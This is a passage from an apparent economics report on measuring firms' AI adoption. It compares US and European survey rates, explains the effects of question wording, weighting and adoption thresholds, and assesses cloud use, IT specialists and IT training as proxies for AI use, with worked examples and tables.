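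The new question produced a rate of 17%, half the projection. The authors point out in a note that the gap is larger when the dates match. The rate under the old question had reached about 10% by October 2025, and the same method predicts 45.4% from that figure. Broadening the question multiplied the American rate by 1.7, whereas the European pattern had suggested a factor between four and five.

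Firm size doesn't explain the gap between the two surveys. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed find that leaving firms with fewer than ten employees out of BTOS, as the European survey does, makes little difference. They favor an explanation based on wording. BTOS has one general question with a few examples, while the European form takes firms through eight technologies one by one. If they are right, many American firms that use AI answer no because nothing on the BTOS form reminds them of what they use.

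Another possibility is that the old American question picked up more than production. The European form has separate boxes for production processes, marketing, administration and accounting, while the old BTOS question had only one box. An advertising agency that wrote copy with AI could fairly have answered yes to the BTOS question, because it used AI in producing a service, but it might have ticked marketing on the European form.

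The measured rates fit this reading. If 10% of American firms used AI in production and 17% used it at all, production users would make up 59% of all users, compared with 21% in Europe. American firms may really be that different. But if only 35% of the firms that said yes to the old question would have ticked production on the European form, the American production rate would be 3.5%. If production users were about a fifth of all users, as in Europe, 17.5% of American firms would use AI. That is almost exactly the rate measured with the new question, so there would be no missing users to explain.

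### Do lists jog the memory?

The main evidence for the memory explanation comes from BTOS. Its two AI supplements, one covering a broader set of technologies and the other a broader set of business functions, both produced higher adoption rates than the single question. Since all these rates come from the same survey, differences between American and European firms can't explain the gap.

The time period covered by each question can explain at least part of the difference in answers. The list of business functions in the recent supplement covered the last six months, while the main question covered only the last two weeks. A firm that used AI in December to prepare its annual accounts and hasn't used it since should answer no to the main question in February and yes to the list. Both answers would be correct, so the discrepancy doesn't imply faulty recall.

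A list can also widen the definition of AI. The Scottish Government's *BICS weighted Scotland estimates* put AI use among Scottish businesses at 25.5% in June 2025, when the American rate was still below 10%. The survey's list runs from text generation to robotics and autonomous vehicles. A factory manager might tick robotics because of a welding robot that repeats one programmed movement, though the robot doesn't learn or decide anything. The factory would then count as an AI user because the list includes robotics, not because the list helped the manager remember using AI.

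Then there are plain mistakes. Suppose that a firm without AI has a 1% chance of wrongly saying yes to any single item. With one question, 1% of non-users become false positives. With eight items, and mistakes that are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong yes is

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%.

If 80 of 100 firms don't use AI, the eight-item list adds about six false users and the single question adds fewer than one. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since a respondent who is careful on one item is usually careful on the others, so the true difference would be smaller. But counting a firm as a user if it says yes to any of the eight items will still include more mistaken yeses than asking a single question.

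As in the EU in 2021, many British firms count as AI users because they ticked a single item on the list. The ONS estimates that about 35% of British firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2026, and that these users averaged about 1.6 technologies each. An average that low means that at least four in ten users reported exactly one technology. Some of them will have remembered a real use because of the list and others will have ticked a box wrongly, but the published rate includes both.

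The European form has no "do not know" option for its technologies, which may also contribute to the transatlantic gap. The American form has one, and firms that choose it are counted much like non-users in the published rate. Without that option, unsure European respondents have to choose an answer, and some will choose yes.

The definition of AI in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* includes data analytics and predictive analytics, without requiring that they involve machine learning. A strict reader could count the joinery's owner as an AI user just for analysing old quotes in a spreadsheet, which the EU survey would record only as data analytics. This difference should raise the American rate, so it makes the gap harder to explain. It also makes BTOS poorly suited to testing data analytics as a proxy for AI use, because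 its definition of AI partly consists of data analytics.

A randomized experiment could separate the effect of memory from other effects. At a response rate of 10%, about 20,000 firms reply to BTOS in each two-week round. The bureau could give half of them the single question and half a list of technologies, both covering the same two weeks. With 10,000 replies in each half and an AI use rate near 20%, the margin of error for the difference would be about 1.1 points before allowing for the survey's weights. The experiment would easily detect an effect large enough to explain the gap between 17% and 45%. Interviewers could then call some of the firms and ask what they had in mind, to find out whether the additional users were real.

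Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a training company's summary of a notice from September, describes a proposal to move three AI questions, including one about generative AI, from the supplement into the regular questionnaire. To save time, only firms that report using AI would see them. An owner who uses ChatGPT but doesn't think of it as AI would answer no and never see the generative AI question, where she might have reported using it. In the 2025 supplement, firms that said they didn't use AI still had to answer that question. The bureau also proposes to run the supplement again.

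## Why do surveys of the same economy report such different rates?

At the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to BTOS. At about the same time, 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, and executives' answers implied that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the three surveys behind these numbers. The surveys differ in their wording, how they weight firms, who answers them and how much use counts as adoption.

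The table lists the American rates, together with an employment-weighted BTOS rate from Bonney and colleagues and the executives' rate without employment weights.

| Survey, around the end of 2025 | Who answers | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Someone at the business | Firms, each counted equally | 18% |
| BTOS | Someone at the business | Firms, by number of employees | 32% |
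| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Firms in the sample, each counted equally | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Firms, by number of employees | 78% |

### Counting firms or counting employees

In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and one has 110, for a total of 200. The large firm and one small firm use AI. The firm-weighted adoption rate is 20%, because two of the ten firms use AI. The employment-weighted rate is 60%, because those two firms employ 120 of the 200 workers. If both adopters were small firms, the firm-weighted rate would still be 20%, but the employment-weighted rate would be 10%.

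The two rates are linked by a simple formula:

employment-weighted rate = firm-weighted rate × (average size of users / average size of all firms).

In the example, users average 60 employees and all firms average 20, so the rate triples from 20% to 60%. Applied in reverse to Bonney and colleagues' rates of 18% and 32%, the formula implies that American firms that use AI have about 1.8 times as many employees as the average firm, and slightly more than twice as many as the average non-user.

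Weighting has a large effect on the US rate because large firms employ most workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen. Firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% and employ 27%. The firm-weighted rate is therefore close to the rate for small firms. In information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60% of very large firms use AI, but there are too few of these firms to raise the firm-weighted rate much.

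An employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose firms use AI, but it is easy to misread as the share who use AI themselves. Suppose that 30 of the 110 people in the large firm and four of the ten in the small one use it. Then 34 of the economy's 200 workers use AI, or 17%. Three correct rates therefore describe the same ten firms: 20% of firms use AI, 60% of workers are employed by those firms, and 17% of workers use AI themselves.

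Allen thinks the American surveys disagree probably mainly because their samples and the units they count differ. Large firms use AI most, and firms with 250 or more employees make up 27% of the executive survey's sample but 2% of the BTOS sample. Weighting the BTOS rate by employment tests this explanation, because it gives large firms the same importance as they have in the executive survey's headline rate of 78%. The weighting raises the BTOS rate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys and leaves 46 unexplained.

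Some of those 46 points must come from the questions, since the executives saw a list of seven categories that included robotics and autonomous vehicles. But those two categories can't account for the whole difference, because text generation with large language models, another item on the list, has an employment-weighted rate of 54% on its own.

### Executives, IT managers and workers

The executive survey is the American part of a larger project. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives, chief financial officers or senior finance managers. Teams at three central banks and an Australian university asked executives in each country the same questions. On average, 69% of firms used AI. The researchers chose executives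 because executives have the best view of how AI will affect their own firms.

The official EU survey tries to reach ICT managers, whereas the European Central Bank's Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises accepts chief accountants. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues describe the bank's respondents as senior executives, such as general managers and financial directors, whom interviewers mostly contact by telephone.

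In the ECB's survey, 77% of German firms used AI in December 2025, while Germany's official rate was 26% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. The ECB weights its rates by economic size, which raises them, but the weighting can't explain a gap this large. Even among euro area firms with fewer than ten employees, which the official German rate leaves out, 60% told the ECB that they used AI.

It isn't obvious whose answer is closer to the truth. The owner of a firm as small as the joinery probably knows best what it pays for. In a company with 3,000 employees, the IT manager probably has a list of software licences, while the chief executive may know only about the projects that reached the board.

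Allen doubts that respondents' ignorance of their firms' AI use explains most of the difference in the United States. About 10 to 11% of BTOS respondents chose "do not know" in late 2025, and counting all of them as users would raise the rate only to 29%. But this calculation misses respondents who wrongly believe that nobody in their firm uses AI, because they answer "no".

Executives may also have reasons to say that their firm uses AI. When ChatGPT was new, firms worried about data security may have preferred not to report using it, but Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as a way of becoming more efficient. How much this affects their answers is unknown. About nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. This is some evidence against exaggeration,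 because executives who wanted to impress the central bank would probably have claimed some benefit.

Surveys of workers provide a third measure. The Real-Time Population Survey asks 5,000 to 6,000 people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and 41% said yes in November 2025. Bonney and colleagues find from the BTOS supplement that workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which account for 41% of employment. The two 41% figures are easily confused, but the second counts everyone employed at those firms, including people who don't use AI.

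The two figures are hard to reconcile, because everyone at those firms would have to use AI and nobody anywhere else could. If half the workers used AI at the firms where anyone does, those firms would have to employ 82% of all workers for 41% of workers to be users. That is close to the executives' 78% and twice the BTOS figure. The comparison is rough, because a household survey also reaches people outside the businesses that BTOS covers, such as government employees. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who fill in BTOS don't know that their colleagues use AI, or don't think it worth reporting.

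Some of this use may be by workers rather than the firm. Workers use AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms use it in a business function. If both answers are right, at least 5% of firms have workers who use AI but do not use it in a business function. A worker survey would count the two joinery staff who draft quotes with AI on their phones, but BTOS would count the joinery because of them only if the owner knew about it and considered it the firm's use.

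Allen argues that this hidden use, often called "shadow AI", is probably no longer a major cause of the differences, because executives now report such high rates. Those rates are a good reason to think executives know about AI use in their firms, but a weaker reason to think BTOS respondents do, since they report much lower rates. European data from 2024 also suggest some hidden use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares workers' reports of generative AI use with the official firm survey. Both rates were low in most groups, but in a few groups many workers used AI while the firms' rate was modest. The authors think employees there may have been using the tools on their own initiative.

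### How much use counts as use

Most adoption questions leave respondents to decide how much use counts as adoption. Worker surveys that also ask how often respondents use the technology show how much the reported rate depends on that decision.

| | Any use | At least once a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workers, generative AI, November 2025 | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| Euro area workers, AI, 2026 | 52% | 44% | 18% |

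The American figures are from Allen's note. The European ones come from the ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) and Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). In both places, compared with counting everyone who uses AI at work, counting only those who use it at least weekly lowers the rate by less than a sixth, and counting only daily users lowers it by about two thirds.

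More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI in a typical week, and the average is 1.5 hours. If that average counts non-users as zero, users spend about 2.2 hours a week on it, which is still a small part of the working week. An executive's own use is a poor guide to the firm's, because a company may use an AI camera system to inspect every part on a production line even if its chief executive has never used a chatbot.

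The ECB asks firms to choose between no current use, "very infrequent use or use in pilot projects/experimentally", moderate use and significant use. In December 2025, 33% of euro area firms chose the experimental category, 31% moderate and 7% significant. A researcher could therefore report an adoption rate of about 70%, 38% or 7% from the same answers. An IT manager who doesn't think a pilot project counts may answer no to a yes/no question, which could explain part of the gap between the ECB's rates and the official ones. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 47% of firms in Germany reported moderate or significant use, still well above the official 37% for the following year.

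Firms judge for themselves what "significant" means. A joinery whose chatbot handles all its enquiries might call its use significant, while a bank with 20 AI systems might call its use moderate. Still, firms' answers are related to their investment plans. According to *Adopting and investing in AI* (2026), by the same ECB economists, firms that don't use AI expected to devote 4% of their investment to it over the next year, compared with 11% for moderate users and 20% for significant users.

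The level of use that counts as adoption also affects how far ahead large firms appear to be. In the ECB's survey, 87% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 60% of those with fewer than ten. But the share reporting significant use is about 7 to 8% in every size class.

One reason is that a large firm has more chances to find at least one example. Suppose each employee has a 2% chance of using AI in a way that the respondent knows about, independently of the others. The chance that a firm with *n* employees has at least one such user is

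1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each employee independently has a 2% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one does is 18% in a firm with ten employees and 99% in a firm with 250. In real firms, employees' use of AI is not independent, because colleagues copy each other and managers buy software for whole departments. But some of the gap between large and small firms in yes/no surveys must arise because large firms have more employees who might use AI.

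The BTOS supplement measures breadth instead, by asking which business functions use AI. Of the American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy and business development, or IT. The other 43% make up only about 8% of all firms. Breadth can be misleading too, because a translation agency that puts every text through AI might tick one function, while a firm that tries a chatbot once in each of six departments might tick six.

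### Investing in AI, and software that may not be AI

Far fewer firms count as adopters when a survey asks whether they invest in AI rather than whether they use it. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: friend or foe for hiring in Europe today?*, a post on the ECB's blog, report that two thirds of firms in the ECB's survey use AI but only a quarter invest in it. They conclude that firms can use AI without investing in it because accessible online tools make it easy to start. The joinery's monthly chatbot fee would probably appear in its accounts as a running cost, so the owner could fairly say that she uses AI but has never invested in it.

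The two answers come from different rounds of the survey. The ECB asked about investment in the second quarter of 2025 and about use in the fourth, so some firms may have started to do both in between. Six months of growth probably doesn't explain the whole gap between a quarter and two thirds. Firms that invest in AI also tend to use it more intensively. Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026), in *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, find that more than 84% of intensive users have invested in AI, compared with 33% of moderate users.

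Investment is therefore a poor measure of AI use. Even if every investor also used AI, a study that counted only investors would miss more than 60% of users. Investment would be a better indicator of intensive use, because the study would miss fewer than one in six intensive users.

A survey can also overstate AI adoption by counting technology that isn't AI. In October 2026, the European Commission published a Eurobarometer poll in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies (firms slightly larger than medium-sized) used "AI and AM", where AM stands for algorithmic management. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) explains that AM covers digital systems that help managers organise staff or make decisions about tasks, schedules, performance or staffing. Such systems can use AI but don't have to.

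The joinery could count towards the 42% without using any AI if it had a program that assigned fitters to jobs by fixed rules. The headline on the EUbusiness page nevertheless calls all these companies AI users. Leaving out the largest companies ought to lower the poll's rate and including other software ought to raise it, but the combined percentage doesn't show which effect is larger. The poll also found that most companies' use was still limited and experimental, so a higher threshold for adoption would probably lower the figure considerably.

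### Counting applications instead of firms

Castellacci thinks better thresholds and weights would not solve the main problem, because a firm is the wrong unit to count. A company may have bought a writing assistant, built its own fraud detector and adapted a standard image model for its factory, so the question of whether it builds or buys AI has no single answer. The paper proposes counting AI applications instead, each defined as a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose.

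It classifies applications along four dimensions. An application can be new only to the firm or new to its market. The firm can develop it in-house or get it from outside. The technology can be analytical (predicting from structured data), perceptual (interpreting images, sound or sensor readings) or generative. The purpose can be efficiency, serving customers or searching for new knowledge. Together, these options give 36 types (2 × 2 × 3 × 3).

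In one of Castellacci's examples, the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant that its competitors can also buy, and applied it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half. A survey with yes/no questions would record that KPMG uses AI, and perhaps that it bought the software, but would miss those records, which made the assistant valuable and which competitors can't buy.

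Castellacci reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms, 35 on adoption and nine on invention. Only four record what firms use AI for, only six compare firms that build AI with firms that buy it, and none records whether an application is new to the market. If an efficiency tool and a research tool have different effects on productivity, a study that counts both as AI adoption will estimate an average of the two effects. Two such studies could disagree because their samples contain different mixtures of applications.

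That is a strong argument for collecting the information in some form, but asking every firm about every application would create a lot of work for respondents. With one question per dimension, the joinery would answer four questions about its chatbot, while a bank with 60 applications would answer 240, more than three times the 72 mandatory items on the whole EU list for 2026. Large firms, which matter most for employment-weighted rates, would have the most work and therefore the most reason to leave the form unfinished.

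The US government's AI register suggests how incomplete survey answers might be. Federal agencies have to report the AI they use, and the 2025 register contains 3,611 applications. Castellacci could classify only 1,140 of them, just under a third, on three of the typology's four dimensions, and the register has no field for the fourth, novelty. Some of the others couldn't be classified because the register's categories don't match the typology, but agencies also filled in whether they had built or bought the application for only 44% of records. A voluntary business survey with a response rate of around 10% would probably not get more complete answers.

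Counting applications would also bring back the weighting problem. If every application counts equally, the bank has 60 times as much influence on the results as the joinery. One chatbot subscription counts as two applications if staff use it for both advertising and invoices. And researchers can't calculate an adoption rate from a list of applications unless the survey also covers the firms that have none.

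Statistical offices could get part of the benefit with less effort by asking each firm that uses AI about its most important application. The EU form already asks about technologies and purposes, but in separate lists, so a firm that ticks machine learning, text generation, marketing and logistics doesn't show which technology it uses for which purpose. A complete grid of eight technologies and seven purposes would need 56 answers, while asking about the main application would need only a handful. The results would leave out minor uses, but researchers could distinguish a firm that forecasts demand with machine learning from one that writes advertisements with a chatbot.

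## How well do cloud use, IT specialists and IT training identify AI users?

In the invented example of 100 firms, the 50 cloud users included 16 of the 20 AI users, but only 32% of cloud users used AI. Real data on cloud services show a similar pattern. In countries where almost every firm buys these services, a "yes" answer does very little to distinguish AI users from other firms.

### Cloud services

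Large AI models need more computing power than most firms own, and the cloud lets firms rent it. Cloud platforms also give developers preconfigured templates for AI applications. In the Bank of Italy study *Embracing the digital transition*, Bencivelli, Formai and colleagues (2025) treat cloud computing as a requirement for AI. If that were strictly true, a researcher could rule out AI in any firm without cloud services.

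Some firms use AI without paying for cloud services. A factory can run image recognition on its own computer, for example, and a free chatbot doesn't count as a paid cloud service. But false positives are the larger problem, because firms buy cloud services for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The French ICT surveys of 2016 and 2018 asked firms which of seven cloud services they bought. Caldarola and Fontanelli (2026), in *Scaling Up to the Cloud*, use the answers to study how cloud use relates to firms' growth. They sort six of the services into infrastructure (data storage, file storage and computing power) and software (accounting, office and customer-relations software). The seventh service is e-mail. They don't count a firm that buys only e-mail as a cloud user, because e-mail is unlikely to change how a firm is organised.

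Neither group separates AI from other uses. The joinery's storage for drawings counts as infrastructure, and so do the processors that another firm rents to train a model. Computing power is the service most closely tied to building AI, but a firm may rent it to run an old payroll program. Firms that buy AI are more likely to get it through office or customer software, because vendors now build AI assistants into these products. In 2018 vendors had no generative AI to build in, so a tick for office software was weaker evidence of AI use than it is today.

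A researcher with the detailed answers can still improve the proxy. Suppose that ten of the 50 cloud buyers in the invented example buy only e-mail, and that one of those ten uses AI. Dropping them leaves 40 cloud buyers, of which 15 use AI. The share of cloud buyers using AI rises from 32% to 38%, while the share of all AI users included falls from 80% to 75%, which is worthwhile for most purposes. Suppose also that 12 firms rent computing power and seven of them use AI. Counting only these 12 raises the share using AI to 58%, but includes only seven of the 20 AI users.

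A firm can also buy a cloud service without having the skills to do much with it. Caldarola and Fontanelli find that cloud software is more strongly associated with growth in small French firms than in large ones, but only if the small firms also use other digital technologies. If firms need other technologies to benefit even from cloud accounting and office software, a cloud subscription alone is weak evidence that a firm is ready for AI.

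### How many cloud users can be AI users?

In spring 2026, 85% of Finnish firms used cloud services and 55% used AI, according to Statistics Finland. These separate totals imply that between 40% and 55% of firms used both.

Of 100 Finnish firms, 15 don't use cloud services. If all 15 use AI, the other 40 AI users must be cloud users. If none of the 15 use AI, all 55 AI users are cloud users. The overlap is therefore between 40 and 55 firms, and the share of cloud users that use AI is between 40/85, or 47%, and 55/85, or 65%. In general, if *c* is the share of firms that use the cloud and *u* the share that use AI, the overlap is

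at least *u* + *c* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *u* and *c*.

Overall, 55% of Finnish firms use AI. Among those that use the cloud, at most 65% do, so knowing that a firm uses the cloud raises the probability that it uses AI by at most ten points. A researcher who counted every cloud user as an AI user would wrongly include at least 30 of every 100 Finnish firms.

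The more firms use cloud services, the less cloud use can help identify AI users. If a share *u* of firms use AI and a larger share *c* use the cloud, at most *u*/*c* of cloud users can use AI, which is 1/*c* times the rate among all firms. In 2014, 17.8% of EU firms bought cloud services, according to EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025*, so cloud buyers could have been up to 5.6 times as likely to use AI as the average firm. By 2025, 52.7% of firms bought cloud services and the limit had fallen to 1.9 times. In Finland, it was 1.2 times in 2026.

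The table gives these limits for several pairs of rates. The Italian figures for 2020 and 2024 come from Bencivelli and colleagues and cover firms with at least 20 employees. The other figures cover firms with at least 10. The AI rates for 2025 come from 9colonne's *Use of artificial intelligence in Italian businesses doubles in 2025* and, for Finland and the EU, The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

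| Firms | Use cloud services | Use AI | Possible share of cloud users that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2020 | 28% | 4% | 0 to 14% |
| Italy, 2024 | 52% | 13% | 0 to 25% |
| EU, 2025 | 52.7% | 20.0% | 0 to 38% |
| Italy, 2025 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 0 to 22% |
| Finland, 2025 | 79.2% | 37.8% | 21% to 48% |
| Finland, 2026 | 85% | 55% | 47% to 65% |

Italy and Finland had almost the same rate of cloud use in 2025, but Finnish firms were more than twice as likely to use AI. At least 78% of Italian firms that bought cloud services didn't use AI.

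Cloud use is just as poor a guide to growth in AI adoption. The share of EU firms buying cloud services rose from 45.3% in 2023 to 52.7% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026). Cloud use therefore grew by about a sixth, while the AI adoption rate grew to two and a half times its earlier level. In Cyprus, cloud use fell from 52.9% to 51.4%, so a researcher using it as a proxy for AI adoption would have reported a decline.

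AI may account for part of the latest rise in cloud use in Finland, because the 2026 survey counts a paid subscription to a text generator as both cloud use and AI use.

Within a country, industries with similar rates of cloud use can also differ widely in AI use. In early 2024, between 40% and 60% of firms used the cloud in every Italian industry that Bencivelli and colleagues studied, while AI use ranged from 3% in textiles and clothing to 29% in a group that includes professional and technical services. Since at least 40% of textile and clothing firms used the cloud, at most 7.5% of those cloud users can have used AI. Cloud use would be much better evidence of AI use for an engineering consultancy.

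Cloud use also identifies AI users poorly among the smallest firms. In a 2025 survey of 5,000 owners of Italian micro-enterprises, described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Bank of Italy*, 36% used the cloud extensively and another 8% to a limited extent, but only 5% used AI. At most about one in nine cloud users therefore used AI.

### Overlaps measured in the same firms

Limits are needed only when a survey publishes separate totals. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) have both answers from the same Danish firms, which they surveyed in 2023 and 2024. They distinguish generative AI from "core AI", which covers machine learning, natural language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. About 31% of firms with at least five employees used core AI.

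Among those users, 88% rated cloud services as pretty important or very important for their IT. Among non-users, 70% did. Put into the formula for the share of flagged firms that use AI, these numbers give

0.31 × 0.88 / (0.31 × 0.88 + 0.69 × 0.70) = 36%.

Cloud use is better for finding firms that probably don't use AI than for finding those that do. Among all Danish firms, 31% used core AI. The share was 36% among firms that considered the cloud important and about 15% among those that didn't.

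These percentages may overstate how well cloud use identifies AI users. Pulito and colleagues count as non-users the 23% of firms that didn't know whether they used core AI. They also warn that cloud services increasingly include AI features, such as AI-powered analytics and coding assistants, so a firm's answers about cloud and AI may partly describe the same purchase.

Eurostat publishes some of the overlaps between AI use and these proxies. Its dataset on AI by industry (isoc_eb_ain2) includes an indicator for firms that use AI and buy any cloud service, which is listed in AllThatStats' *Statistical classification of economic activities in the European Community (NACE Rev. 2)*. Dividing this indicator by the share of firms that buy cloud services gives the share of cloud buyers that use AI. Dividing it by the AI adoption rate gives the share of AI users that buy cloud services. Researchers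 can calculate both shares without individual firms' answers.

Another indicator in the dataset covers firms that analyse data but don't use AI or buy intermediate or sophisticated cloud services. In euro area industry (manufacturing, energy, water and waste), these were 15.9% of firms in 2023 and 13.4% in 2025, according to DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* (2025). Using purchases of these cloud services as a proxy for AI use would correctly classify all these firms as non-users.

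It is tempting to read the decline as a sign that these firms were adopting AI. But a firm also leaves the group if it buys better cloud services or stops analysing data, and the indicator doesn't show which of these happened. The changes in individual countries are also very uneven:

| Industrial firms that analyse data without AI or the more advanced cloud services | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
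| Belgium | 20.3% | 9.2% |
| Germany | 19.1% | 13.8% |
| Denmark | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| Estonia | 5.5% | 15.6% |
| Czechia | 7.9% | 19.6% |

Czech and Estonian firms are very unlikely to have given up AI on that scale. More of them probably started to analyse data, or to describe what they already did as data analytics. The indicator for firms with both AI and cloud services is much easier to interpret as a measure of AI.

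### What AI users say they changed

An overlap shows which technologies firms have at the same time, but not whether they got one because of the other. The first AI supplement to BTOS, which ran from December 2023 to February 2024, asked AI users what they had changed in the previous six months in order to use AI. Firms could choose several answers. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, report these shares, counting each firm equally:

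| Change made in order to use AI | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Trained current staff to use AI | 20.8% |
| Developed new workflows | 19.7% |
| Bought cloud services or storage | 12.4% |
| Changed how they collect or manage data | 8.0% |
| Used vendors or consultants to install or integrate AI | 7.8% |
| Hired staff trained in AI | 2.0% |

Half of the AI users had made no changes. Bonney and colleagues think this is likely because firms were at an early stage and still working out what to reorganise. Some may also have had little to reorganise. Marketing automation was the most common application, used by 28% of AI users, and a firm can subscribe to such a tool without changing the rest of its IT.

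These percentages measure changes that firms made because of AI, not how well each proxy identifies AI users. The 12.4% is the share of AI users for which AI led to a purchase of cloud services. The share that have cloud services must be higher, because a firm that already had them when it started using AI would not need to buy more. It would leave that box empty, but a cloud proxy would correctly identify it. Similarly, the 2% that hired AI-trained staff exclude firms whose existing specialists took on the work.

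If 12.4% of firms that use AI buy cloud services because of it, a study that follows firms from year to year and looks for new cloud purchases would miss most of the firms that start to use AI. AI adoption would also barely change a country's rate of cloud use. If 10% of firms use AI, these purchases involve 1.2% of all firms, and some of those firms already used cloud services.

Large firms made somewhat more changes. Weighted by employment, 26.6% of AI users developed new workflows, 22.8% trained staff and 14.0% bought cloud services. Firms that expected to use AI in the following six months planned many more changes than current users had made. Of these firms, 41.9% expected to train staff, twice the share of current users that had done so. Weighted by employment, 43.9% expected to buy cloud services.

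Some of that difference may be real, because firms preparing for more demanding uses of AI need more cloud capacity and training than firms that have only tried a chatbot. But people also tend to plan more than they carry out, so a proxy based on intentions to train staff or buy cloud services would include many firms that never follow through.

The list of options also affected the results. The draft questionnaire, *Proposed Supplement Questions*, included hiring AI-trained staff but not training existing staff. The final version added that option, and training existing staff was the most common change firms reported. Without it, a firm that had only trained its staff would have had to choose "other" or "no changes", and AI would have appeared to need even less preparation.

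The U.S. Census Bureau asked the question again in its second AI supplement, which started in November 2025, and kept training on the list. But the second supplement covers AI use in any business function instead of only production, so it includes more firms whose light use of AI requires few changes. The wider definition should raise the share answering "none", while two more years of experience may have lowered it. A simple comparison of the two supplements can't separate these effects.

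### IT specialists

A firm that builds its own AI needs someone to prepare the data, fit the model and connect it to the firm's other systems. 9colonne reports that a lack of skills was holding back more than 60% of the Italian firms that had considered AI but not adopted it. Having IT specialists should therefore indicate AI use better than having cloud services, since far fewer firms have specialists and their work is closer to what AI requires.

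However, most small firms that use AI don't build it themselves. Among Danish users of core AI with up to 100 employees, Pulito and colleagues find that only about 30% to 37% developed it internally, compared with more than half of larger users. Even these figures overstate in-house development, because "internally" includes building an application on someone else's platform. If two thirds of small users get their AI from outside, the indicator would miss the many that may have no specialist.

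It also flags firms whose specialists, like the joinery's technician, do not work with AI. Danish data on education suggest that the kind of specialist matters.

Pulito and colleagues linked their survey to official registers of each firm's employees in 2022. In both firms that used core AI and firms that didn't, 24% of employees had an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). But 14% of employees at AI users had a university degree in a STEM subject, compared with 6% at non-users. Employees with a STEM education below university level made up about 10% of the workforce at AI users and 18% at non-users.

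STEM education is only a rough proxy for working in IT. Many employees with vocational technical training are probably electricians or mechanics, and some good programmers studied a non-STEM subject. Still, the comparison is a reason to ask firms what their specialists do or what qualifications they have, not only whether they employ any.

Firm size creates another difficulty because large firms are more likely both to employ IT specialists and to use AI. The two can therefore go together even if employing specialists doesn't make a firm more likely to use AI. Suppose a country has 900 small firms, of which 16% use AI, and 100 large ones, of which 50% do. These rates are close to Italy's in 2025. Suppose also that 100 of the small firms and 80 of the large ones employ specialists, and that within each size group, firms with specialists are no more likely to use AI than firms without.

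| | With specialists | Of which use AI | Without specialists | Of which use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 100 | 16 | 800 | 128 |
| Large firms | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| All firms | 180 | 56 (31%) | 820 | 138 (17%) |

Firms with IT specialists are almost twice as likely to use AI as firms without them, purely because they are more often large. Knowing which firms have specialists therefore helps a researcher guess which ones use AI, but it adds nothing if the researcher already knows each firm's size. And if firms with IT specialists turn out to be more productive, the reason may simply be that large firms are more productive.

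### IT training

IT training takes effort, so it may be a better sign that a firm is changing than employing an IT specialist, who may have been there for ten years. Training is also the adjustment that American AI users reported most often. However, the European question counts training in any IT skill, which makes it a weaker indicator of AI use.

A rough calculation shows how much the broad wording matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms use AI and that four of those 20 train their staff to use it, about the American share. Suppose also that a quarter of the other 96 firms, with or without AI, train staff in some other IT skill. Then 28 firms would answer yes to the general question: the four that train staff in AI, four of the other 16 AI users, and 20 of the 80 non-users. Only eight of these 28 firms (29%) use AI, not much more than the 20% among all firms, and the question misses the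 other 12 AI users.

A question about training in AI would flag only the four firms that provided it. All four would be AI users, but the question would miss the other 16 AI users. More specific wording removes the false positives but still misses firms whose staff taught themselves to use AI, which is easy with a chatbot.

Training can also come before or after adoption. The American question covers training that firms provided in order to use AI, so in many firms the training probably resulted from the decision to adopt. Pulito and colleagues raise the same problem with skills. In Danish firms that use core AI, a larger share of employees have AI-related skills than in other firms, but skilled employees may have made adoption easier, or the firm may have recruited them because it was planning to adopt. The order matters little when training is used as a stand-in for AI use, as long as the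 two go together, but training that took place after adoption can't help a researcher predict it.

### Has generative AI loosened the link?

A firm that wants to predict which customers will leave needs orderly records and someone who can fit a model to them, but its employees can start using a chatbot in a browser right away. If generative AI needs so little preparation, cloud use, IT specialists and IT training should identify a smaller share of the firms that use it than of the firms that use predictive models.

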